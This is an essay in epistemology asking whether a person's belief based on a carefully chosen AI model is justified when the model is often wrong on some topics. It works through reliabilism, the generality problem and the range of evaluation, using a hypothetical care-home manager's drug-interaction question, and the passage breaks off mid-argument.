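# Justified reliance on AI advice when a well-chosen model errs on some topics

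## The question, and the ideas needed to ask it

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, have long asked when a person may properly believe something based on a source such as a witness, an encyclopedia or a fuel gauge. The same question now arises for language models, the AI systems that answer questions in ordinary prose. One model can be very good on some subjects and poor on others, so a person can choose a model with care and still believe its answer on a subject where it is usually wrong. Is that belief *justified*, meaning epistemically proper to hold?

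In a hypothetical example, Nadia manages a small care home. She tries several models on questions whose answers she already knows and picks the one that does best. Over the next year she asks it 1,000 questions.

| Subject | Questions | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common subjects | 800 | 768 | 96% |
| Local tax law | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Rare drug interactions | 50 | 20 | 40% |
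| All | 1,000 | 908 | 90.8% |

Drug questions make up a twentieth of what Nadia asks but account for about a third of the model's errors (30 of 92). She has never seen this table and knows only that the model did well when she compared it with the others.

One afternoon she asks whether two uncommon medicines are safe together, reads the answer, and believes it because the model gave it, which philosophers call *deference*. Is the process behind her belief 90.8% reliable or 40% reliable? Both figures correctly describe something. Most people would be glad to have a source that is 90.8% reliable, but with one that is 40% reliable, if all 50 questions were yes-or-no questions, she would do better to believe the opposite of whatever it told her.

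### True, known, blameless, justified

Nadia's belief could have several merits, and they are easy to run together.

It could be true, and on the invented numbers it is true 20 times in 50. It is fairly common for a belief to be true without being justified. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, describes someone who believes for no good reason that the number of stars is even, and happens to be right. On most accounts, a justified belief can also be false, since a careful person can be wrong.

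It could be knowledge, which takes more than truth and justification. Edmund Gettier published the standard demonstration in 1963, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* retells one of his cases. Smith has very good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified, but it is true only by luck, so it isn't knowledge. Nadia faces a similar problem even if she gets one of the 20 correct answers. Her source errs on 30 of 50 such questions and could easily have given her a falsehood, so it is hard to call her belief knowledge. It is much less obvious whether her belief is justified.

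Nadia's belief could be blameless and still fall short of the standard. Beddor describes a driver whose speedometer has just broken, without any sign that it has. The limit is 60 mph, the dial reads 59, and the car is doing 61. The driver is speeding but has a good excuse. Perhaps Nadia has one too, because she took more trouble over her choice than most people would.

Beddor is wary of this move in the case of Renée, a woman whom a demon feeds false perceptions all her life. Some philosophers call her beliefs blameless but unjustified. Beddor asks what she ought to believe instead and finds no good answer, since it would be odd for her to doubt the coffee she seems to be drinking. Nadia has an alternative that Renée lacks, because she can suspend judgment and ring a pharmacist. "Blameless but unjustified" therefore fits Nadia better than Renée, though this alone doesn't show that it is the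 correct description.

### Goldman's reliabilism

The figures in the table are relevant to justification only if reliability is. Alvin Goldman gave the classic argument that it is in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He wanted to explain justification without using terms like "evidence" or "good reasons", because they are also evaluative and would themselves need explaining.

Goldman tried several principles of the form "if a belief has such-and-such a feature, it is justified", and found that each one allowed beliefs with disreputable causes to count as justified. In one example, Humperdink studies pseudo-logic with Elmer Fraud, whom he has no reason to trust. Fraud teaches that any "or" statement with at least 40 distinct parts is very probably true. Humperdink meets such a statement, one part of which is "I exist", and believes it because of Fraud's rule. His belief can't be false, since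 nobody can believe anything without existing, but he hasn't noticed this. The belief is plainly unjustified because of how he came to hold it.

So Goldman looked at what causes beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalization produce unjustified beliefs, and they tend to lead to error. Perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection produce justified beliefs, which are mostly true. Goldman's proposal, *reliabilism*, is that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, roughly one that tends to produce true beliefs. The more reliable the process, the better justified the belief. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it far off, and beliefs from distant glimpses are more often wrong.

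The theory doesn't require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman declined to say how much reliability is enough, because he thought the ordinary notion of justification is vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the threshold must be above one half, and presumably well above it. Even this rough threshold creates a problem in Nadia's case, because a rate of 40% fails any threshold a reliabilist is likely to set, while 90.8% passes many of them.

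Goldman's theory is also historical: whether a belief is justified depends on how it was formed as well as on the believer's current state. When someone infers a belief from other beliefs, Goldman requires that those other beliefs be justified and that the inference mostly yield true conclusions from true premises. Suppose Nadia reasons that the model is usually right, that it has given this answer, and that the answer is therefore right. Her comparison of models is then part of the belief's history. If she simply reads the answer and believes it, it is less clear that the comparison is part of the process that formed her belief.

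Goldman also does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable, or to be able to defend the belief. A person who has long forgotten some compelling evidence may still be justified in the belief it once supported. *Evidentialists*, the main rivals of reliabilists, instead hold that a belief is justified when the believer's evidence supports it. On that view, the table matters to Nadia's justification only to the extent that her evidence reflects what is in it.

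Reliabilists disagree about where a belief-forming process ends. Goldman, with some hesitation, included only events inside the believer's nervous system, which excludes a language model. The model's accuracy still matters, because the success rate of believing its answers depends on what the answers are. Sanford Goldberg goes further. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes his view that when one person believes another's word, the justification depends partly on the reliability of the speaker's own thinking.

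### Types, tokens and the generality problem

What exactly has a success rate of 90.8%? Nadia's forming this belief on this afternoon happened once. Philosophers call such a single occasion a process *token*. A token leads to a truth or a falsehood and that is the end of it. Only a process *type*, a kind of process that many tokens share, can produce truths 80% of the time, to take Goldman's figure. Reliability therefore belongs to types, and every token falls under a great many of them. Nadia's falls under at least these:

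- believing this model's answers to her questions (90.8%)
- believing this model's answers to her specialist questions, tax and drugs together (140 of 200, or 70%)
- believing this model's answers about rare drug interactions (40%)
- believing this model's answer to this very question on this very afternoon (100% or 0%)

Goldman saw the difficulty in 1979. If a type of process is so narrow that it has only one instance, it is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, and a belief is justified if and only if it is true. Goldman believed that people ordinarily think of process types broadly, but could not say how broadly, and tentatively suggested admitting only processes that can take inputs with any content. This was meant to exclude believing whatever the Pope asserts. That process would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible, but Goldman still would not have called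 the resulting beliefs justified. Nadia's case is close to this one, except that her source is a language model, which is fallible, and she has compared it with others.

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, turned the difficulty into a general objection. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and believes there is a maple tree near the house. Her belief is obviously justified. The process that produced it belongs to several types, which differ in reliability. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and of judging from a characteristically maple-like appearance, which is more reliable. It is also a case of classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally a bad way to identify trees, although here the obstruction is a window pane. The *generality problem* is to say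 which type has to be reliable for Smith's belief to be justified. Until reliabilists solve it, Conee and Feldman argue, their theory is "radically incomplete" and has no implications about any particular belief.

They also set three conditions on an answer. First, it must rest on a principle. Picking the type case by case to get the verdict one wants explains no more than saying that a horse won a race because it was "the suitable type" of horse. Second, the types it picks out must have success rates that plausibly correlate with how justified the beliefs are. Third, it must stay reliabilist. Recognizing only two relevant types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would give sensible verdicts everywhere, but it would be evidentialism under another name. This condition is easy to break in Nadia's case. Anyone who says that the relevant type is "trusting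 a model where one has good reason to trust it" is already using the notion of a good reason to settle whether her belief is justified.

Conee and Feldman judged the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Reliabilists have since proposed several, using categories from everyday talk or from cognitive science, and some reply that rival theories face the same problem. The dispute can look academic in Smith's case, because everyone agrees that her belief is justified and the only question is how a reliabilist can reach that verdict. There is no such agreement in Nadia's case, and the verdict depends on which type the reliabilist chooses.

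Conee and Feldman note that even after settling the type, a reliabilist must specify the situations over which to count successes and failures, here called the *range of evaluation*. For their purposes, they borrow a formula from William Alston, on which a process type is reliable if it would produce mostly true beliefs across many kinds of situation that people ordinarily meet. But people meet different situations. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks Nadia's model 500 common questions and 500 about rare drug interactions, and the model is as accurate on each subject as it is for Nadia. Both users rely on the same process type, believing this model's answers, but its reliability is 90.8% over Nadia's questions and 68% over the pharmacist's.

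Reliability can also change over time. Weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, so a reliabilist has to say which period counts when judging a belief that rests on a forecast (Frise 2018, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia). The same problem arises if a developer updates a model between Nadia's comparison and her question.

### Testimony or instrument?

Philosophers also dispute what sort of source a language model is. Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, supports classing its answers as *testimony*, the word of a speaker, arguing that testifiers differ from instruments in their capacity to deceive and that engineers can design robots to deceive. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects both labels, because theories of testimony assume a speaker who has intentions, answers for what she says, and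 can be an object of trust, while theories of instruments deal with gauges and dials and leave out the content of sentences. Freiman proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs". Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, argues that the classification depends on the user. Someone who takes an answer at face value treats the model as a testifier. Someone who has learned that it mistranslates a certain technical term, and mentally corrects it, treats the model as an instrument, like a clock known to run ten minutes fast. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that people reply "That's not right" to a chatbot but would hardly say it to a thermometer. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) grants a model the products of testimonial practice but denies it the standing of a testifier. The philosopher John Greco lists four competing models of how people come to know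 things from generative AI in an abstract in the conference program for UC Irvine's *Knowledge Technology and Society* (2026).

Nadia's problem arises whether AI advice is treated as an instrument's reading or as testimony. As Iizuka reports, Ernest Sosa requires an instrument to be reliable in the situation at hand before its readings can justify anything, and Jennifer Lackey requires a speaker's testimony to be reliable before a hearer can gain knowledge from it. A thermometer can be accurate in a living room but useless in a kiln, and a neighbor can be right about football but wrong about medicine. In either case, one has to ask which readings or remarks to count when judging reliability.

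The model's accuracy may not be the whole of the process, however, because users can reject answers that look wrong. Iizuka offers a simple calculation. Let *a* be the probability that an answer is true, and *b* the probability that the user judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an answer she believes is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

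With *a* at 60% and *b* at 90%, this comes to about 93%, so a discerning user can form good beliefs from a mediocre source. The same 90% filter would raise the accuracy of Nadia's drug answers from 40% to about 86%. But if a user can do no better than a coin toss, *b* is 50% and the formula returns *a* unchanged. Nadia isn't a pharmacist. She may well be good at spotting wrong answers about common subjects but unable to spot them about rare drug interactions, and then her filter would be weakest on the topics where the model is least accurate.

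### Confidence, and three views

A model may also attach a confidence level to each answer. It is *calibrated* if about 90% of the answers it gives Nadia at 90% confidence are correct. It has *discrimination* if its confidence tends to be higher for the 908 answers it gets right than for the 92 it gets wrong.

Three views differ on what would justify Nadia's belief. On the *selection view*, reliably choosing a generally reliable model justifies the beliefs one takes from it. On the *topic-accuracy view*, the model has to be reliable on questions like the one she asked. On the *evidence view*, justification depends on her evidence about how reliable the model is on the question at hand.

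## The view that choosing the model reliably justifies the belief

The selection view builds on the one thing Nadia plainly did well, comparing several models before choosing one. If comparisons like hers usually lead to a good model, and a good model usually gives true answers, then the beliefs she forms this way are usually true. For a reliabilist, that is a strong reason to call them justified.

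### Choosing a model as acquiring a method

In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman divided the ways people form beliefs into *processes*, which are native, such as seeing and remembering, and *methods*, which are techniques people have to learn. G. J. Mattey's lecture notes *Reliabilism* give statistical analysis and the reading of instruments as examples of methods. Alston, in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*, complains that Goldman says little about how to tell the native from the acquired. But people have to learn to consult a language model, so believing what a particular model says is a method however that distinction is drawn.

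Goldman then asked how people acquire methods. He called the processes involved *second-order processes*, and held that a belief formed by a method is fully justified only if the person acquired the method through a suitable second-order process. Suppose Nadia's brother uses the same model as she does, but chose it because he likes its logo. He gets the same answers with the same accuracy, but most people would say that his beliefs have a flaw that hers don't. The most attractive feature of the selection view is that Goldman's requirement explains this flaw.

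However, the requirement doesn't make a good choice sufficient. According to Mattey's notes, Goldman's 1988 paper *Strong and Weak Justification* requires a belief formed by a method to meet three conditions. The method must be reliable. The person must have acquired it by means that are reliable or "meta-reliable", meaning they tend to produce reliable methods. And she must neither believe, nor be justified in believing, that the method is unreliable. Choosing well therefore cannot replace the method's own reliability. Nadia's comparison may satisfy the condition on acquisition, but a selection theorist still has to show that the method she acquired is reliable. That depends on whether the method is "believe this model", which is reliable (90.8%), or "believe this model about rare drug interactions", which is not (40%).

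Goldman's reply to an objection from Roderick Chisholm supports the broad description. Chisholm objected that reliability is too easy to get, since someone might learn the number of planets by reading tea leaves at one exact minute of one afternoon, a method that happened to work and that nobody uses again. Goldman answered that a person must represent a method in her head to use it, and nobody includes the time of day, so the method is just reading tea leaves. By the same reasoning, Nadia's method is asking her model, because she never formed a separate rule for drug questions.

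The same paper also contains a warning for the selection view. Goldman judged whole systems of rules by the share of true beliefs they produce. He noticed that a bad rule could get a "free ride" on the good ones, so he required that no subset of the rules have too low a share of truths. "Free ride" describes Nadia's drug answers rather well, since her many common questions keep the overall accuracy high despite the low accuracy about drugs. But the requirement excludes those answers only if "believe the model about drugs" is one of her rules. If her only rule is "believe the model", she has no separate rule about drugs that could fail the requirement.

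### Does she do the same thing on every topic?

A selection theorist can argue that Nadia follows only one rule. Whatever the topic, she types a question, reads the answer and believes it. A theory that sorts belief-forming processes by what happens in the believer should therefore put all her beliefs from the model into one type, with a reliability of 90.8%. Several reliabilists have proposed theories of roughly this kind to solve the generality problem, but these theories support the argument less well than one might expect.

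Lyons's theory in *Algorithm and Parameters* is the most helpful. On this theory, two beliefs come from the same type of process if the believer's mind used the same step-by-step procedure (the algorithm) with the same settings (the parameters). Parameters are general psychological variables that affect processing in a lawlike way, such as mood, attention, or how closely an image matches a stored template. A difference in "mere content" doesn't create a new type. For example, recognizing a dog and recognizing a cat are the same type of process, because no psychological law separates them and, as far as anyone knows, no injury could destroy one ability and spare the other.

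Lyons applies this to a case very like Nadia's. A woman identifies birds by a single algorithm and, without knowing it, is much more reliable with some species than with others. Neither the species nor her reliability affects how her mind processes what she sees. So, at least in some such cases, all her bird beliefs come from one process and are equally justified, including those about species she consistently gets wrong.

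To make this easier to accept, Lyons describes someone who "multiplies" by adding. Asked for 2 × 2, he correctly answers 4. Nobody thinks his belief is justified, although his method never fails on that problem. Lyons argues that if a bad process doesn't justify the beliefs it happens to get right, a good process should still justify the beliefs it happens to get wrong. He reports that two reliabilists, Michael Bishop and Klemens Kappel, think this is the wrong answer about the birds.

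Lyons's theory removes more from the process type than a selection theorist wants, though it might seem to make Nadia's belief about the two medicines as well justified as anything else she learns from the model. Lyons discusses an uncle who comes to believe something about immigrants by watching Fox News. The process type depends on how the uncle's mind handles the testimony, including any affinity for the channel that makes him readier to accept it. The channel's identity is part of neither the algorithm nor the parameters.

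The same goes for Nadia's model. If her brother trusts it as readily as she does, his beliefs come from the same type of process as hers, and so do those of a stranger who trusts a much worse model just as readily. The figure of 90.8% applies to "believing *this* model", which is not a type that Lyons recognizes. The selection view needs a type that includes the model and leaves out the topic, but this theory leaves out both. Lyons also sets aside whether a person must have acquired a process reliably, so the theory doesn't take Nadia's careful choice into account that way either.

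The topic may matter after all, because one of the parameters Lyons lists for testimony is how well it fits the hearer's background beliefs. Nadia knows a good deal about common subjects and hardly anything about rare drug interactions. If that affects how her mind handles the answers, her beliefs about drug interactions come from a different process than her beliefs about common subjects. Lyons expects this to happen quite often in real cases. A birdwatcher who is better at identifying blue jays than crows may be checking seven features for a jay and only two for a crow, and the number of features checked is a genuine parameter.

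Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that the relevant type depends on the evidence on which a person bases a belief. Lyons describes this type as "believing that *p* on the basis of *e*". If *p* is a blank that any of the model's answers can fill, this is the broad type the selection view needs. But Lyons takes *p* to be the particular proposition believed, and objects that the proposal leaves out how the same mechanism performs on other contents. On that reading, Nadia's type is "believing that these two medicines are safe together because the model says so", which is even narrower than "believing the model about drugs" and doesn't help the selection view.

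Other philosophers look to how ordinary people classify processes. According to Lyons, Martin Jönsson (2013) found that people usually classify them coarsely, as seeing, hearing, remembering or having a hunch. In *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, Olsson (2011) argues that the generality problem is partly an empirical question about how often people agree in their judgments of reliability. Work in cognitive psychology makes him optimistic that they often do, but he says more experiments are needed to settle the matter. Most people would probably describe Nadia as having "asked the AI", which is the classification the selection view requires.

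Olsson's later chapter, *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, offers a rule for picking the relevant type, which Lyons quotes. The rule starts with the most specific category in a given classification that the belief falls under, and checks whether that category is reliable. The relevant type is the broadest category with the same status, reliable or unreliable. If the most specific everyday category for Nadia's belief is "asking the AI", that category is reliable and the rule supports the selection view. But people may also recognize the category "asking the AI about medicines", since "You asked a chatbot about your medicines?" is an ordinary thing to say. If they do, and the category covers questions like hers, then the most specific category is unreliable, and the rule cannot pick "asking the AI", which is reliable.

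Lyons also objects that, unless something limits how specific a category can be, this approach faces the problem of single-instance types that Goldman noticed in 1979. He adds that a theory of how people judge justification need not be a theory of which beliefs are justified.

### The arithmetic of a two-stage process

A selection theorist could avoid these disputes by treating the choice of model and the use of it as one long process. Suppose Nadia's way of comparing models picks the 90.8% model 95% of the time, and otherwise picks a model that is right on 70% of the same questions. The share of true beliefs is then

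0.95 × 0.908 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.8976, or about 89.8%.

This figure is respectable and, unlike the 90.8%, accounts for the risk of choosing badly. But it averages over two models and over every topic Nadia asks about, and both kinds of averaging cause problems.

Someone who follows Nadia's procedure could have the bad luck to end up with the 70% model. The 89.8% figure applies to her process as well as to Nadia's. If justification depends on the two-stage process, her beliefs are exactly as justified as Nadia's, although they are true about 21 percentage points less often. One can accept this, since careful people are sometimes unlucky, but it departs from Goldman's 1988 conditions. Those conditions require the method she acquired to be reliable, so the relevant figure is 70%.

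Averaging over topics is a worse problem. Nadia's preferred model is right on 40% of questions about rare drug interactions. The two-stage process would give true beliefs on between 38% and 43% of these questions, depending on whether the other model were always wrong or always right about them. Choosing the model more reliably would not help with these questions, because a procedure that always picked the 90.8% model would raise the overall figure by about one percentage point but still be right on only 40% of them.

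Most of the 89.8% reliability comes from the models on offer rather than from Nadia's care, since 80.4% of her beliefs would have been true if she had tossed a coin between the two models. Hatfield (1986), in *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability*, raised a general form of this problem against Goldman. One of Goldman's examples of a basic process is the mind's habit of searching memory for beliefs that fit with a new one. Hatfield objected that this habit has no reliability of its own, because whether it leads to truth or error depends on whether the person's stored beliefs are mostly true. Comparing models is similar. Even a careless person will end up with a good model if all of them are good, and being careful won't help someone find a good one if all of them are bad at drug questions.

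On Goldman's picture, as Hatfield describes it, one would have to test a "method-fixer" by watching it work across a wide range of circumstances. For Nadia's comparison, this means asking how often it finds the better model for various kinds of work. If she tried the models only on common subjects, her procedure could be excellent at finding a model for common subjects and no better than chance at finding one for medicines. (Whether comparisons like hers find the better model anything like 95% of the time is an empirical matter, which a later section takes up.)

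### Leaving the choice to certifiers

Nadia is one person with a handful of test questions, but a better-equipped institution could choose the model for her. A reliabilist theory of computer output called *computational reliabilism* fits this idea. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it in 2018, at first for computer simulations, and Durán later extended it to some forms of machine learning. Under this theory, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational process, even when nobody can follow the computation step by step. Durán and Formanek also expect people to be able to give reasons for thinking the process reliable, and they list four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

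None of these requires Nadia to understand how a language model works, but she could hardly carry out most of them herself. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic theory and argue that most users must depend on *certifiers*, institutions that test systems against recognized standards while other experts monitor their work. Certifiers would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a "construction model", a document that lists the main design choices, the problems the developers foresee in particular uses, and what they have done about them. In Goldman's terms, a good certifier is a second-order process that a whole society can share. This is probably the strongest form of the selection view, because a certifier, unlike Nadia, can ask a model thousands of drug questions.

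However, Schmidt and Blatt's other arguments weaken the theory's support for the view. They hold that reliability belongs to the system and its user together. If a robot's screen reads "door, 100%", a novice concludes that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits is more cautious, so the same output can be part of a reliable process or an unreliable one. Their main example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so an officer in a contaminated laboratory, where the source may not be solid, forms beliefs reliably only if she knows about this limit. They therefore want certification to cover the training of users as well as the machine. Nadia would learn from such a certificate which questions *not* to ask, but she could not infer from it that she may believe the model because it is good overall.

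They also argue that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the moral stakes, if stakes affect justification at all, which is disputed. This is a problem even for someone who is sure that the broad type is the right one. A source that is 90.8% reliable is wrong about once in eleven answers. That error rate may be acceptable for planning a care home's weekly menus, but it is alarming for deciding which medicines to give together.

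However, Alston thinks it unreasonable to demand the same reliability of every way of forming beliefs. A colleague's motives are hard to work out, so a careful belief about them can be justified even though such beliefs are wrong much more often than beliefs about what is directly in front of us. Rare drug interactions are hard too, which might seem to reduce the reliability Nadia needs. But Alston still allows for an absolute minimum, and Goldman's threshold is above one half. Taken by themselves, the drug answers are 40% reliable, which is below that threshold however hard the topic is.

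### The inspector who doesn't look

All the arguments so far assume that a high share of true beliefs is the right goal, but they differ on which share to count. Adler (2005) argues against this assumption in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*.

A company knows that exactly one in every 1,000 of its widgets is defective. It gives each of its two inspectors, Smith and Jones, a detector. Smith plays a video game and stamps every widget "OK" without using his detector, so he is right 999 times in 1,000. Jones uses hers on every widget with care and skill, but it is hard to operate and she makes three errors in 1,000. Smith is therefore more reliable than Jones. He offers to bet his manager that he is right whenever the two of them disagree. On Adler's figures he would win about three bets in four, because sound widgets are so common that most of Jones's "Defect"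 verdicts are false alarms.

The manager isn't persuaded, and Adler thinks that's right. Jones can know that a widget is sound, but Smith can't, because he would stamp it "OK" even if it were defective. Smith can be 99.9% confident that each widget is sound, but he isn't entitled to say outright that it is.

Adler considers whether a third inspector, Brown, could rescue the reliabilist. Brown uses the detector and also accounts for the rarity of defects. When his detector reads "OK", the probability that the widget is sound is 99.9997%, so he beats both other inspectors, and he does look at the widgets. Adler replies that this only postpones the question. When Brown's detector reads "Defect", he must either accept the reading outright, as Jones does, or treat it as one more probability, as Smith would.

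On common subjects, Nadia is more like Jones than Smith. Smith's verdict never changes, whereas the model's answers depend on the question and, where the model is accurate, tend to follow the facts, so using it is like using a detector. But Nadia judges topics the way Smith does. She gives tax, medicines and everything else the same verdict, "the model can handle this", without checking. She would therefore believe the model even on a topic where it was hopeless, as she does on rare drug interactions.

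Smith has a better excuse than Nadia. Every widget is equally likely to be the bad one, so he can't judge a widget by its type. Her model's errors cluster on drug questions, and she can see which subject a question belongs to. She hasn't checked how the model does on each subject, but Smith hasn't switched on his detector either.

The selection theorist can point out that Adler still allows Smith to be 99.9% confident, so perhaps Nadia may be about 90% confident in each answer she gets. That confidence is justified for an answer drawn at random from the thousand, but it is justified for the answer about the two medicines only if she is entitled to ignore that answer's topic, which is the point in dispute.

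### Justified, but not knowledge

A better reply separates justification from knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *global* reliability, across all or many of a process's uses, from *local* reliability, in situations close to the one at hand. Goldman's 1986 account of knowledge requires both. A selection theorist can therefore say that Nadia's belief is justified because her method is globally reliable, but isn't knowledge because the method is locally unreliable. On this reply, people who feel that something is wrong with her belief are correctly noticing that she lacks knowledge.

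Goldman's best-known example supports this view. Henry is driving through the countryside and sees a real barn, but he doesn't know that the area is full of fake barns that look real from the road. The usual verdict is that his belief that he sees a barn is justified but isn't knowledge. Lyons explains that a reliabilist can agree because Henry recognizes silos, tractors and sheds by the same process, so a few fake barns hardly affect its overall reliability. Likewise, a well-chosen model's errors on drug questions hardly affect the overall reliability of the process by which a user comes to trust its answers.

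Whether Nadia's case matches Henry's depends on whether the model is part of the process that forms her belief. Henry's eyesight is fine and the trouble lies in the landscape, whereas the trouble in Nadia's case lies in the source she relies on. Goldman and others keep the process inside the believer's head. On their view, the model is part of Nadia's surroundings, just as the barns are part of Henry's, and the two cases match. Goldberg counts the workings of a human speaker as part of the process when a hearer believes what the speaker says. If we treated the model similarly, the fault would be inside the process, and the comparison with Henry would fail.

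So the reply is serious, and it may well be correct for a low-stakes question from a user with no reason to single out any topic. But it has consequences that are hard to accept. For the hospital pharmacist from the earlier example, who asks far more drug questions, the same model is only 68% reliable. Suppose she and Nadia ask it the same question about two medicines and both believe its answer. If global reliability is measured over each user's own questions, Nadia's belief is much better justified than the pharmacist's, because Nadia asks more questions about other topics. A selection theorist can avoid this by fixing one range of questions for everybody, but then needs a reason for choosing that range over one made up of drug questions.

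If the reply fails, a selection theorist might fall back on what Goldman in 1988 called *weak* justification, which amounts to blamelessness. Mattey's notes give Goldman's example of a person in a pre-scientific culture who predicts the future by a method such as astrology. The method is unreliable, but the person doesn't believe that it is and has no reliable way of finding out. Nadia may not have even weak justification, because she could have put twenty drug questions to the model and asked a pharmacist to check the answers. Goldman admits that it is vague which tests are "available" to a person, but it is reasonable to expect the manager of a care home to phone a pharmacist.

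The other awkward consequence follows from the idea that Nadia does the same thing on every topic. A colleague might use the same model but slow down when she sees the names of two medicines she has never heard of. She reads the answer twice, finds nothing in it she can assess, and then believes it. Attention is one of the parameters on Lyons's list, so her belief comes from a different type of process, one she uses mostly on unfamiliar subjects, where the model is often wrong. On this view, her belief is therefore *less* justified than Nadia's, although she took more care. A selection theorist will want to say that the colleague's hesitation gave her a reason to hold back that Nadia lacked. But Nadia read the same two names, and her belief counts as more justified only because she didn't stop to think about them.

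## The view that accuracy on the topic decides

Nadia and her colleague both believed an answer about rare drug interactions. On the topic-accuracy view, neither belief is justified, because the model gets 40% of such answers right. It makes no difference that her colleague hesitated and Nadia didn't. The hospital pharmacist's belief is unjustified for the same reason, however many questions she asks about other subjects.

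These verdicts are plausible, but they depend on counting only the drug questions, and that choice needs a reason. The reason can't be that the model is bad at them, because then we would be picking the cases to fit a verdict we had already reached. Buijsman (2023) looks for a better reason in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, using AI systems as his main examples.

### Counting fewer cases

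Buijsman thinks AI shows that only some uses of a process should count toward its success rate. Most reliabilists seem to assume that all of them should.

In his example, a user uses an image-recognition system to identify what is in a picture she can't see. She knows little about the system except, perhaps, that somebody tested it and found it accurate. It outputs "dog", and she believes there is a dog in the picture. The developers may have measured an accuracy above 90% on their test images, but those are a tiny sample of the images the system could receive. Many possible images are nonsense, such as static, and the system usually has no "I don't know" output, so it labels them as objects anyway. Small changes to a photograph of a yellow bus can change the label to "ostrich".

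Counting only realistic images doesn't help much. Buijsman cites a 2019 experiment in which Alcorn and colleagues tested a system on vehicles at unusual angles. The system recognized the vehicles perfectly in their typical positions but got 97% of the possible poses wrong, and it mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplow.

These systems are unreliable when judged over all possible inputs. But Buijsman argues that people can get justified beliefs from them, so reliability must be judged over fewer inputs. His argument depends mostly on the claim that these beliefs can be justified. He supports it with self-driving cars, which do rather well on highways, and with simple models that beat people at pricing the kinds of houses they were built for. A skeptic could deny the claim, but the same reasoning would then cast doubt on beliefs based on eyesight, which also fails in many conceivable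 conditions.

None of this refutes the selection view yet. A selection theorist can leave out static and upside-down buses and count only the questions people actually ask. For Nadia, that gives 90.8% again. It takes a further argument to show that only questions like the one at hand should count.

### Barns and faces

Small ranges also carry a risk, which *Transglobal Reliabilism* (Henderson and Horgan 2006) illustrates with a variation on the fake barns. Athena and Fortuna are in an area full of barn facades, where all the yellow buildings, and only those, are real barns. Athena has long experience of barns and judges by their general look, so here she is often wrong. Fortuna saw her first barn, a yellow one, yesterday and now takes any yellow building for a barn, so here she is always right. Most people would still say that Athena's beliefs are justified and Fortuna's aren't.

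Counting only local cases seems to give the opposite result. Henderson and Horgan conclude that a justified belief must come from a process that is *transglobally* reliable, meaning reliable across a wide range of possible environments. Athena's way of recognizing barns meets this standard and Fortuna's doesn't.

The philosopher Peter Graham replies that the standard is too high. In one of his examples, reported by Buijsman, a bird recognizes mates just by the color of their beaks. This would fail in many other places, but it works where the bird lives and is a perfectly good way for it to find a mate. Graham thinks the problem with Fortuna is that her rule works by sheer luck. He concludes that justification requires *non-accidental* reliability, which comes from natural selection, learning or something similar. Buijsman adopts this condition and thinks AI systems can meet it. Engineers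 adjust a system to reduce its errors on a set of examples, so it is no accident when the system does well on similar cases.

Graham also proposes limiting the range to the circumstances that are normal for the process, meaning those in which it acquired its function. Buijsman doubts that this works for AI. The training data may leave out ordinary things, such as a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which one system read as a speed-limit sign. The designers' intentions are no better a guide to what is normal. The designers of GPT-3, an early large language model, probably didn't foresee many of the tasks it turned out to be good at, and it would be strange if that meant nobody could get justified beliefs from it on those tasks.

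Buijsman argues against giving "normal" its everyday meaning, citing a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that classified people's gender from photographs. The systems were about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate in the worst case, where a coin toss would get 50%. The gap between groups reached 34.4 percentage points. These figures describe systems of that time, but the argument depends only on accuracy differing between groups. All the faces were normal in the everyday sense, and people used the systems on all of them.

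This case is a problem for the selection view. Suppose half the photographs come from the group on which the system is most accurate and half from the group on which it is least accurate, and it is right about 82% of the time overall. If justification requires 80% accuracy, all of a user's beliefs are justified, even those about faces where the system is not much better than chance. If it requires 90%, none of them are, even those about faces where the system is right 99% of the time. Buijsman finds it more plausible that only the beliefs about the first group are justified.

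A selection theorist who agrees with Lyons that the birdwatcher's beliefs are equally justified for every species can resist this by saying the same about faces. But the birdwatcher's uneven accuracy comes from her own single way of looking at birds, while the uneven accuracy on faces comes from a source that other people built and could have tested on each group.

### Similar contents and similar inputs

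Buijsman's own proposal restricts the range to cases that involve beliefs with *similar contents* and have *inputs similar* to the actual one. Reliability over those cases must also be non-accidental.

The restriction on content is there because a system can be good at one kind of answer and bad at another. Image-recognition systems, for example, have been good at teapots, cats and hammers but bad at screens and printers. To judge a belief that there is a hammer in the picture, Buijsman would count the cases in which the system reports a hammer and those in which it misses one.

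The restriction on inputs uses a measure of distance. Buijsman mentions one that Wachter and colleagues used in 2017:

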